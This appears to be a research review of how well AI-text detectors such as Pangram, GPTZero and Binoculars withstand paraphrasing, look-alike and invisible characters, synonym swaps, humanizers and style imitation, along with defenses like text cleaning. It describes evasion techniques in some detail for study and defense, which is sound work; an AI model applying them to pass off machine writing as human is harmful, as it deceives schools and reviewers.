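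Three years later, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, weakened detectors to a similar degree with fluent text. They built a paraphraser, DIPPER, by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter language model on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. The model received one translator's sentences in shuffled order, along with the surrounding text, and learned to produce the other translator's version. It can therefore reword and reorder whole paragraphs. The team paraphrased each machine text only once and did not use a detector to guide the paraphrasing.

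On text from GPT-2, DIPPER cut DetectGPT's TPR at 1% FPR from 70.3% to 4.6%. When GPT-3.5 continued Wikipedia articles, DIPPER cut the TPR of OpenAI's classifier from 30.0% to 15.6%, but when GPT-3.5 answered questions, the TPR fell only from 40.5% to 38.1%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defense that relies on content alone. The company behind a language model would store everything the model writes, then check whether a submitted text closely matches a stored one. With 15 million stored texts, this method found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages at a 1% false positive rate. The method cannot find text from a privately run model, and the company would have to keep its users' outputs. It would probably also flag a student who asked a chatbot to polish an essay, because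 the stored version has the same content as the student's draft.

### Two benchmarks of blind attacks

Two benchmarks from 2024 compare many attacks that require no knowledge of the detector. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than six million texts, with machine text from 11 language models in eight kinds of writing, and applies 11 alterations. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that six of the 12 detectors tested caught, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR on unaltered human texts. The invisible characters have zero width.

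| Detector | No attack | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Synonyms | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa | 56.7 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 99.1 | 43.5 | 80.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 |

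The same alteration can severely weaken one detector and help another. Dugan and colleagues conclude that attacking an unknown detector is difficult because the attacker cannot tell which alteration will work. They suggest that synonyms and paraphrases helped OpenAI's detector because the models that produced them are from the same period as GPT-2 and were trained on similar data.

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors against 12 attacks, some of which changed the prompt or interfered with the text while the model was writing it. Performance fell by 35% on average. Neural detectors kept about 90% of their original AUROC, and probability-based detectors about 60%. A few typos or look-alike characters in a text of about 120 tokens could push most detectors below chance.

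The HC3 detector withstood character edits in *Stumbling Blocks* but detected no machine-written text after the look-alike attack in *RAID*, probably because *RAID* made more edits. *Stumbling Blocks* changed at most one character per word, while *RAID* replaced every letter for which its program had a look-alike.

The strangest result is that OpenAI's detector flagged 99.9% of the machine texts altered with invisible characters, even though these characters make a text as unlike ordinary machine text as look-alikes do. This counts against a general version of Wolff and Wolff's inference. But if the detector also flagged every human text with invisible characters, the 99.9% would not show that it can distinguish machine text from human text. The RAID collection includes altered human texts, but its developers published results only for altered machine texts.

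### Altering the human texts too

Honest writers' texts also change before a detector scores them, for instance when a grammar checker corrects them or when copying from a web page adds odd characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore applied every attack to both human and machine texts.

Let *S* be a detector's score, *H* a human text, *M* a machine text, and *H*_a and *M*_a the same texts after attack *a*. The usual test gives a one-sided AUROC:

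AUROC₁ = chance that *S*(*M*_a) > *S*(*H*)

The two-sided AUROC replaces the human text with its altered version:

AUROC₂ = chance that *S*(*M*_a) > *S*(*H*_a)

Suppose a detector scores three human texts at 20, 30 and 40, and three machine texts at 35, 45 and 55. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. An alteration then adds 30 points to each machine text, raising the scores to 65, 75 and 85. These are above the scores of all the unaltered human texts, so the one-sided AUROC is 1. But if the alteration also adds 40 points to each human text, those score 60, 70 and 80. The machine text then scores higher in only six of the nine pairs, so the two-sided AUROC is 0.67. A threshold of 41, which flagged none of the human texts before the alteration, now flags all three.

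Shill and Nandi tested RADAR, the HC3 detector and seven probability-based detectors, three of which were versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different language models. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They used DetectRL's raw texts because in one of its ready-made test sets a third of the texts labeled human were machine-written. They tested 11 attacks on RAID and seven on DetectRL, which gave 162 detector-attack pairs. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of one half of the unaltered human texts and confirmed that it flagged about 1% of the other half.

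On the one-sided measure, AUROC rose under attack in 39 of the 162 pairs, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. On the two-sided measure, no pair had a significant gain and 93 had a significant loss. Shill and Nandi state that every significant one-sided gain on RAID became a significant two-sided loss, but their results show this for only 16 of the 18 gains. In the other two pairs, the two-sided score fell slightly.

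Invisible characters produced the most extreme cases. The first row of the table is for the simplest detector, which averages the log-probability of a text's tokens. The last column gives the share of altered human texts above the 1% threshold.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | One-sided | Two-sided | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
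| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, smaller model | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, recommended models | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 99.9% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% |

On DetectRL, the log-probability detector flagged all 1,440 altered human texts, probably because the attack inserts the same character over and over. A language model soon learns to predict that character, so the whole text looks very predictable. A better language model may learn the pattern more easily, which would explain why Fast-DetectGPT flagged far more altered human texts with the models its developers recommend, even though it was slightly more accurate with them on ordinary text.

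The two neural detectors failed in a different way, flagging none of the altered texts, human or machine, at the 1% threshold. Yet RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose to 0.96, so by that measure alone the attack would seem to have helped the detector.

A student's own essay is unlikely to contain an invisible character after every letter, so the 98% figure is not an estimate of how often a school would accuse innocent students. Shill and Nandi did not test texts with only a few invisible characters, which are more likely to occur by accident. The figure matters more if someone can tamper with another person's file.

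The fair comparison depends on whose text changes. When a few students disguise machine-written essays and everyone else submits ordinary ones, only the machine text changes, so the one-sided comparison is fair. The two-sided comparison is fair for changes that can happen to anyone's text. It also shows whether an attack has removed the difference between human and machine text or only shifted the scores of both in the same direction.

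### What cleaning repairs

Sanitization means cleaning a text before scoring it. Shill and Nandi's program deletes invisible characters, reduces repeated spaces to one, and uses a table of 47 look-alikes to restore the original letters. It also applies NFKC, a standard procedure that converts variants of a character to a common form.

Cleaning the text almost completely reversed these attacks at the original thresholds. After cleaning, the nine detectors caught 99% to 100% as many machine texts as before the attack for invisible characters, 90% to 100% for extra spaces, and 86% to 103% for look-alike characters. Cleaning also cut the log-probability detector's false-positive rate on human texts with invisible characters from 98.5% to 1.0%. Extra spaces alone had cut the true-positive rate of the HC3 detector, which also responds to line breaks, from 23% to zero.

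Text cleaning needs a table of look-alike letters to stop attacks that use them. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) attacked a RoBERTa detector with look-alikes, and 41% of the machine texts evaded it. Unicode normalization (NFKC) alone did not change that rate, because it does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. Adding a table of look-alikes cut the rate to 2%.

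A longer table of look-alike characters can do harm. When Shill and Nandi used the full official list of 1,861 look-alikes, cleaning changed 15% of the RAID texts that had not been attacked, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then wrongly flagged more human texts. Even the short table could corrupt a genuine Greek or Russian word in an English essay. It also covered nearly all the characters that the RAID program inserts, so it suited that attack unusually well. On DetectRL, where the look-alike attack also replaces words, cleaning restored only 16% to 91% of the detectors' earlier performance.

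Some commercial detectors may already clean their input. GPTZero caught the same share of RAID's machine texts, 66.2%, whether they were altered with look-alike characters, invisible characters, extra spaces or extra paragraph breaks. This strongly suggests that its software removes such changes before scoring. Originality apparently did not remove look-alike or invisible characters when the RAID team tested it in January 2024, since it caught 85.0% of unaltered machine texts but under 10% of those with either alteration.

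Wolff and Wolff's 0.26% therefore applies mostly to uncleaned text. But cleaning cannot recover a word that an attacker has deleted or replaced, because the text doesn't show the original word.

### Synonyms

The synonym attack replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical RAID text. On an automatic measure, it preserved the meaning better than DIPPER did (0.92 against 0.87, where 1 means identical). The table shows Shill and Nandi's results.

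| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR, before | After | AUROC, before | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, smaller model | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Average log-probability | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| RADAR | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most synonyms are less probable than the words they replace, so the attack removes the predictability that a probability-based detector measures. It also makes human text less predictable, but by a smaller amount, so the two-sided AUROCs stay fairly close to the original values. This is of little use to a school, because honest students have no reason to swap a fifth of their words, and the school's detection threshold would still miss most of the altered machine essays.

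At the 1% threshold, the synonym attack made the HC3 detector catch about a quarter fewer machine texts and RADAR a third fewer, so Shill and Nandi's conclusion that synonyms barely affect trained classifiers slightly understates the effect. Both detectors had caught few machine texts before the attack. Binoculars caught more after the attack than either of them had caught before it.

The attack is also weak. According to the RAID paper, it used BERT to generate likely replacements for each word, kept those with the same part of speech and a similar meaning, and chose the most probable ones without consulting a detector. The result therefore doesn't show how detectors would perform against an attack such as TextFooler, which uses the detector's scores to choose each word. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, TextFooler succeeded 72% of the time against an ordinary fine-tuned detector, so the neural detectors'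 apparent resistance to synonyms may disappear once an attacker can use their scores.

Creanga and Dinu tried word swaps guided by a detector's scores, and for 49 of 50 texts they found no swap that lowered the score enough to be useful. This is weak evidence of robustness, because at its default threshold their detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. Their results are also hard to interpret because they report a perfect AUROC on those abstracts but could not find a threshold that worked, even though a perfect AUROC means one exists.

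### Ordinary and purpose-built paraphrasing

DIPPER's paraphrases raised the one-sided AUROC of five of the nine detectors on RAID, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the 1% threshold. For Binoculars, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 while the TPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68. The two measures can move in opposite directions because paraphrasing makes the machine texts' scores more alike. Texts that had scored very low move up past many human texts, which raises the AUROC, while some that had scored just above the threshold drop below it, which lowers the TPR.

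A loss of six percentage points is much smaller than DetectGPT's collapse in 2023, and on DetectRL five of the nine detectors caught more machine texts after paraphrasing. The likely reason is that DIPPER is itself a language model. Shill and Nandi argue that it adds its own machine style to the text. Wang and colleagues had suggested the same after some detectors first did worse and then recovered as the amount of paraphrasing increased. Human texts acquire this style too. After DIPPER rewrote the human texts from RAID, Binoculars flagged 14% of them as machine-written, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%.

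Older detectors remain vulnerable. The log-probability detector's true positive rate fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on RAID, so part of the change since 2023 comes from better detectors.

Asking an ordinary chatbot to make a text sound human may be equally ineffective. Creanga and Dinu's detector still detected 95% of the texts after a small open model had rewritten them this way three times, though its high false-positive rate again makes this result less impressive.

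Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defense, with the detector scoring fresh paraphrases of a suspicious text instead of the original, whose wording an attacker might have chosen carefully. On unaltered texts, this lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81, because paraphrasing gave human and machine texts the same style and hid much of the difference between them.

Rewriting designed to evade detection still works. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught more than 80% and more than half of these texts, respectively. After a commercial humanizer rewrote the texts, each detector caught about 4% or less. Masrour and colleagues had reported catching 97.5% of humanized text with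 a detector trained on such text, so the choice of humanizer seems to matter a great deal.

The humanizer reduced the share of long words and of typical academic vocabulary, both of which correlated with higher detector scores before the rewriting. Karr and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove how the tool works, and they did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning. But if the tool lowers the score by changing several such properties at once, it does something DIPPER was never trained to do. The attack by Rivera Soto and colleagues that beat every detector on single documents was also built specifically to evade detectors.

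### Honest writers who use a chatbot or an editor

A student who uses a chatbot only to improve an essay is much more likely to be flagged than one who submits it without AI edits. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025), the older probability-based detector GLTR flagged 6.8% of purely human texts, but 40.9% after GPT-4o had made what the study calls extremely minor edits. When a small Llama 2 model made the edits, the commercial detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, and two others, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 43% and 65%.

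Shill and Nandi object that the study's thresholds were not set for a low false-positive rate. With thresholds set for a 1% rate, their own nine detectors flagged 5% to 14% of human texts from DetectRL that a language model had polished. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts that software had translated into another language and back, while the other eight detectors flagged almost none.

Karr and colleagues found higher rates for two commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.5. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after Gemini refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates were 80% and 49%, but some of those abstracts may have contained machine writing before Gemini refined them.

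Some of these flags are correct, because Gemini was instructed to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so part of the final wording was machine-written. But a school would be wrong to treat the score as evidence that the student didn't write the essay.

Suppose 200 of 900 honest students polish their essays this way, which their university allows, and another 100 students submit humanized machine essays. If Pangram's rates on the older abstracts applied, it would flag about 129 of the honest students and one or two of the 100 who submitted machine essays.

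Editing by people has smaller effects. Park and colleagues compared non-native writers' documents before and after professional editing and found that the scores of only seven of 13 detectors changed enough to matter in practice. Binoculars flagged 0.1% or less of the documents written before ChatGPT, both before and after editing. LastDE+, another probability-based detector, flagged 19.9% of them before editing and 27.3% after.

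Even shortening a text can cause false positives. When Shill and Nandi cut human texts to 50 words and kept the threshold they had set on longer ones, RADAR flagged 61% of them as machine-written. Binoculars was stable at every length.

### Generators compared with attacks

Shill and Nandi also scored unaltered text from 11 generators, both when the model always chose the most probable word and when it sampled from its probabilities. This gave up to 22 combinations of generator and word-choice method. The table compares each detector's AUROC range across these combinations with its largest loss under any attack on RAID.

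| Detector | Best combination | Worst combination | Difference | Largest loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1.000 (ChatGPT) | 0.430 (MPT) | 0.570 | 0.181 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, smaller model | 1.000 (GPT-4) | 0.425 (MPT) | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Average log-probability | 0.978 (GPT-2) | 0.334 (MPT) | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| RADAR | 0.971 (GPT-4) | 0.597 (Mistral) | 0.374 | 0.017 |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.943 (Mistral's chat model) | 0.321 (MPT) | 0.622 | 0.705 |

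For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator made more difference than the worst attack. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat. Each combination has only about 33 of the 720 machine texts, so the results would vary by chance alone, and the table picks the two extremes. The loss under attack, by contrast, is an average over all the generators.

However, the much larger samples in the RAID paper show the same pattern. At 5% FPR, Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but 45.2% of those from MPT, an open model without chat training. On randomly sampled text from three such open models, the detector's TPR fell from 72.4% to 0.6% when the models used a setting that discourages repeated words. Nobody had edited these texts. Most students use chat models, which are easier to detect, so a school would rarely see the hardest cases. But two studies of the same detector can reach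 opposite conclusions if only one uses text from chat models.

Both of Shill and Nandi's collections are in English and date from 2024, so the generators in them are old. They tested only detectors that anyone can download and run, and left out attacks that use special prompts or retrain the generator. Their figures for character attacks do not apply to a commercial product that cleans its input, and a school cannot tell from a vendor's published accuracy whether the vendor's product cleans its input.

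## Does robustness carry over to new attacks, styles and models?

The claim that detectors are robust enough to use mostly concerns commercial products, and much of the evidence for it comes from the company that sells Pangram. Researchers who don't sell detectors have since tested Pangram and its competitors on disguised text, imitations of particular writers and text from new models. In these tests, Pangram almost never flagged writing from before ChatGPT, but it missed anywhere from about 1% to nearly all of the machine text.

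### Plain, short and humanized text

The most favorable results come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. For each human passage, four models of the time (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Claude 4) each wrote a counterpart of similar length.

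The table shows the results for three commercial detectors. The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5. The last column covers the same machine-written passages after a commercial humanizer rewrote them. Ranges run from the best to the worst result across models or, for humanized text, across combinations of model and genre.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain machine text missed | Humanized text missed |
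|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–5% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 26–77% |
| Originality | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 2–21% |

On plain text, Pangram made fewer false accusations than GPTZero, but GPTZero missed fewer passages from three of the four models. The difference between them is much clearer on humanized text. Weighted by the number of passages, Pangram missed about 1% of it, Originality 5% and GPTZero 56%.

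The fourth detector, OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa model for GPT-2, appears to have flagged 95% of human passages. That is hard to believe, because it flagged only 6.6% of human texts on RAID at the same threshold. Jabarian and Imas may have mixed up its two labels.

Their headline error rates are lower than those at a threshold of 0.5 because they fitted a separate threshold to each genre. They chose the one with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates on the same passages they were testing. Pangram's fitted threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A school can't do this because it would already have to know who wrote what. The humanizer figures probably use fitted thresholds too, because Originality missed under 5% of the humanized passages in every genre, but at 0.5 it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's plain ones.

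The humanizer was not very good. One published sample contains the phrase "a lot less pipe decision-making", followed by a note to the writer suggesting better words. A student would have to repair such an essay by hand, and the study did not test repaired text.

On passages under 50 words, Pangram missed about 2% of machine-written text and GPTZero about 9%, as calculated from the published rates. Both also flagged more human text at this length, up to 2.5% of restaurant reviews for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Originality returned no score for some of these passages.

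### A cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to compare detectors whose scores use different scales. An institution sets a policy cap, the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag, calibrates every detector to that cap, and then compares how much machine text each one misses.

| Cap on FPR | Pangram misses | Originality misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
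| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7–51% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much of its ability to detect machine text. GPTZero missed 100% of the machine passages under that cap, apparently because it gave its highest possible score to 14 human passages, and the cap allows only about ten. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 would also miss every machine passage. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero did nearly as well as Pangram.

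The sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test the 0.01% cap, because a single passage is already 0.05% of it. Pangram's measured rate under that cap was 0.05%. The 0.5% result is better supported, but it applies to novels, reviews and news, not student essays. The passages also come from public collections, which may have been in the detectors' training data.

A university could check the cap on its own students' older essays. If a detector flags none of 600, it very probably flags fewer than 0.5% of essays of that kind, because a detector that flagged 0.5% would pass all 600 only about 5% of the time.

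### Imitating a known writer

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tested detectors on text disguised by imitating an author's style, without a humanizer. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, each model also wrote on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain texts. Epoch removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on format.

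| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain machine text, missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of bloggers, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of scientists, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The plain-text result fits other recent tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 plain machine texts. Most of Originality's false flags were on fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages.

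The imitations matter more for schools, because a student can easily give a chatbot five old essays. The effect might be smaller for a student than for these authors, whose published work was probably in the models' training data. All three detectors still caught most of the imitations, a much better result than the older detectors achieved in Gao and colleagues' test of personalized text.

The miss rate depends partly on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return this verdict, meaning that a text is partly human and partly machine-written. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because a model had written every word. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's misses from 30 to 18 of 297 (6%) and GPTZero's from 32 to 26 (9%). It would have added no false positives in this test, since neither detector called any human passage mixed. On real application essays from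 before ChatGPT, however, Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Each applicant also submits several essays, so the chance of at least one false flag is higher for an applicant than for a single essay.

The highest miss rates come from very few texts. Pangram missed 16 of 33 Gemini imitations of scientists (48%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33, which is too small a difference to establish which detector is better on them. Even zero misses in 33 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Pangram missed only 4 of Claude's imitations, and the gap between 16 and 4 is too large to attribute to chance alone, though it is the most extreme of several contrasts.

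### Humanized abstracts

Karr and colleagues found that detectors also did worst against a humanizer on scientific writing. They used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini refined each abstract both with and without the full article, and also wrote a new one from the article.

Before humanization, the detectors did better when Gemini had written more of the abstract. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts Gemini wrote and GPTZero missed about 15%, but both missed many more of the abstracts Gemini had only refined. After humanization, both missed at least 96% of the machine versions.

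Agreement between the two detectors also fell. The rank correlation between their scores dropped from above 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between verdicts beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), dropped from about 0.5 to 0.2. A second detector is little help here, because Pangram and GPTZero together would catch at most about 7% of the humanized abstracts, even if they never caught the same one.

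The humanizer also reduced how often Pangram flagged human writing, from 14.9% of the unedited recent abstracts to 3.3%. Honest authors who fear a false accusation therefore have the same reason as cheaters to use a humanizer.

Pangram flagged 2% of the recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues warn institutions to expect higher rates outside the sciences. But Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any field, so theologians' ordinary style can't fully explain the difference. Undisclosed chatbot use seems a more likely explanation.

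### How to label a lightly edited text

Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that Gemini had refined. That is a 36% miss rate if the refined abstracts count as machine-written, or a 64% false positive rate if they count as human-written. Karr and colleagues report both readings and warn against combining them in one table of errors.

This kind of editing went well beyond correcting grammar, so their best-known conclusion, that honest editing carries more risk than humanized cheating, holds only where the rules allow such editing.

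Other evaluators define machine prose differently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, apply the label to any human text that has passed through a language model, although the lightest edits in one of their collections changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so they left these edited texts out of its accuracy score. Detectors also differ in how they classify edited text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram classified 74.7% of human reviews polished by a model as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5% that way. On Karr and colleagues' abstracts, GPTZero was the more likely of the two to classify text as human.

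Evaluators should probably keep edited human text as a third class and report how often a detector flags it. Each institution can then decide under its own rules whether a flag is an error. It might also help to judge who had the ideas. When Desai and colleagues asked the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 about prose and ideas separately, it correctly attributed the ideas to a human in 99% of the texts that a model had rewritten or polished.

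### New models

A detector can fail on text from a new language model even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each of 4,000 abstracts, published in the journal PNAS before 2019, to key points and then write it out again. They standardized the typography before training RoBERTa detectors on the results, so the detectors should not have learned to rely on leftover formatting.

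A detector trained and tested on the same model version typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Detectors trained on newer versions could also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

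Vocabulary largely tracked these failures. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies *P* and *Q* of two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

The divergence between two versions is 0 if they use every word at the same rate and 1 if they share no words. If one model wrote "show" 90% of the time and "reveal" 10%, and another did the reverse, the divergence would be 0.53. Across all pairs of versions, detection was worse when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the furthest from any predecessor. A detector's operator could therefore compare a new model's vocabulary with that of older ones to get an early warning of detection failures, although the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes them.

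Collecting text from every version did not fully solve the problem. Running all 23 detectors side by side caught nearly all the machine-written text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram behaved more like the single detector. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026, three months after the tested version of Pangram, so that version could not have been trained on Muse-Glimmer's output. Across all the models, however, the miss rate had no clear relation to release date.

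### Why the results are compatible

Pangram's miss rates look contradictory when set side by side.

| Test | Pangram version | What happened to the text | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | May 2025 | One humanizer, six everyday genres | about 1% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Imitation of a known author | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | Ordinary rewriting of abstracts | 6.5–79.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | Another humanizer, abstracts | 97–98% |

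These results can all be right, because each test made a different change to a different kind of text. The two humanizer studies differ the most, probably mainly because they used different humanizers. Genre may also matter, since all the worst results come from scientific prose, which the Chicago corpus lacks. Text length does not explain the gap, since Pangram caught at least 95% of humanized product reviews that averaged under 100 words before rewriting.

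Some of the misses are also the vendor's choice. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't sell them because they flag more human writing.

These four tests measure what happens when someone disguises a text once and submits it without checking it against the detector, and none trained an attacker against the detector's score. Checking helps an attacker a great deal, as Ren and colleagues found when they set an AI agent against Pangram. A journalist did something similar by hand in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. The journalist found in preliminary tests that Pangram was weak on text that rhymed or repeated itself, and 86% of 588 machine samples built around that weakness then passed as human. That figure reflects one flaw rather than Pangram's general accuracy, and the journalist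 was still fairly impressed with the detector. Masrour and colleagues did train an attacker against Pangram's own detector, but only once, on a fixed set of successes.

A stronger test of commercial detectors would combine imitation with training against a detector, as Rivera Soto and colleagues did in their attack on style.

### Updates date every result

The software behind all these figures has since changed. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 on May 13, after text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for several weeks. Versions 3.3.1 and 3.3.2 followed on May 15 and May 18. The company said version 3.3.2 changed under 3% of predictions. At that rate, up to 30 of a university's 1,000 essays could get a different result within a week.

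Pangram publishes its version numbers, but Epoch AI points out that vendors can update a detector without notice. A school should therefore record the version and date with every score it keeps, so that anyone reviewing an accusation can check whether published error rates apply to the version used.

Test results are even harder to check once a company retires the version tested. Pangram Labs launched a new text detector in July (SiliconANGLE, *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection*, 2026) and withdrew version 3 at the end of September, so nobody outside the company can now rerun Epoch's test on the same version.

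The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the vendor's claims that Pangram 4 has a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and detects 98.83% of text from 13 humanizers. The false-positive claim has held up well so far. In *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English human texts. The humanizer claim has held up less well. On one outside collection of 200 humanized texts in *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 caught 78.5%, compared with 98.1% of the undisguised originals.

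Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated. They recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that institutions can reset their thresholds. The May episode suggests that yearly audits would be too infrequent, and that each major language model release should trigger a new one.

### Would hiding the score help?

A vendor could make attacks harder by returning a verdict without a score, selling only to verified institutions or limiting the number of queries. Withholding the score would hamper attacks that rely on it, such as TextFooler.

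Price already limits queries to some extent. Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder, so scoring a 500-word essay costs 25 cents. The strongest attack in *Iron Sharpens Iron* needed an average of 191 queries per text against a hardened detector, which would cost about $48 per essay at that price. That would deter most students, but not a company that sells a humanizer, because it can train a rewriting model once and spread the cost over all its customers.

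An attacker may be able to use a general-purpose model as a stand-in for the vendor's detector. Desai and colleagues found that the best of these models now recognize machine text about as well as Pangram 4.1. On 1,000 recent news articles, they agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time. They also estimate how much of a text a machine wrote and quote the telltale passages. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Anyone can therefore get detailed feedback from a model that Pangram's makers don't control. However, agreement on ordinary text does not guarantee that a text altered to fool the stand-in will also fool Pangram. Nicks and colleagues found that such transfer varied widely between detectors, and Desai and colleagues did not test for it.

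Hiding scores would also create problems for honest users. A university needs scores to set its own policy cap, and outside researchers need them to measure how much a change in formatting affects a detector's output. A vendor could give scores to institutions and auditors under contract and give the public only verdicts. That might slow people who search for weaknesses by trial and error, but it would not have affected Epoch's imitations, which the models wrote without feedback from a detector.
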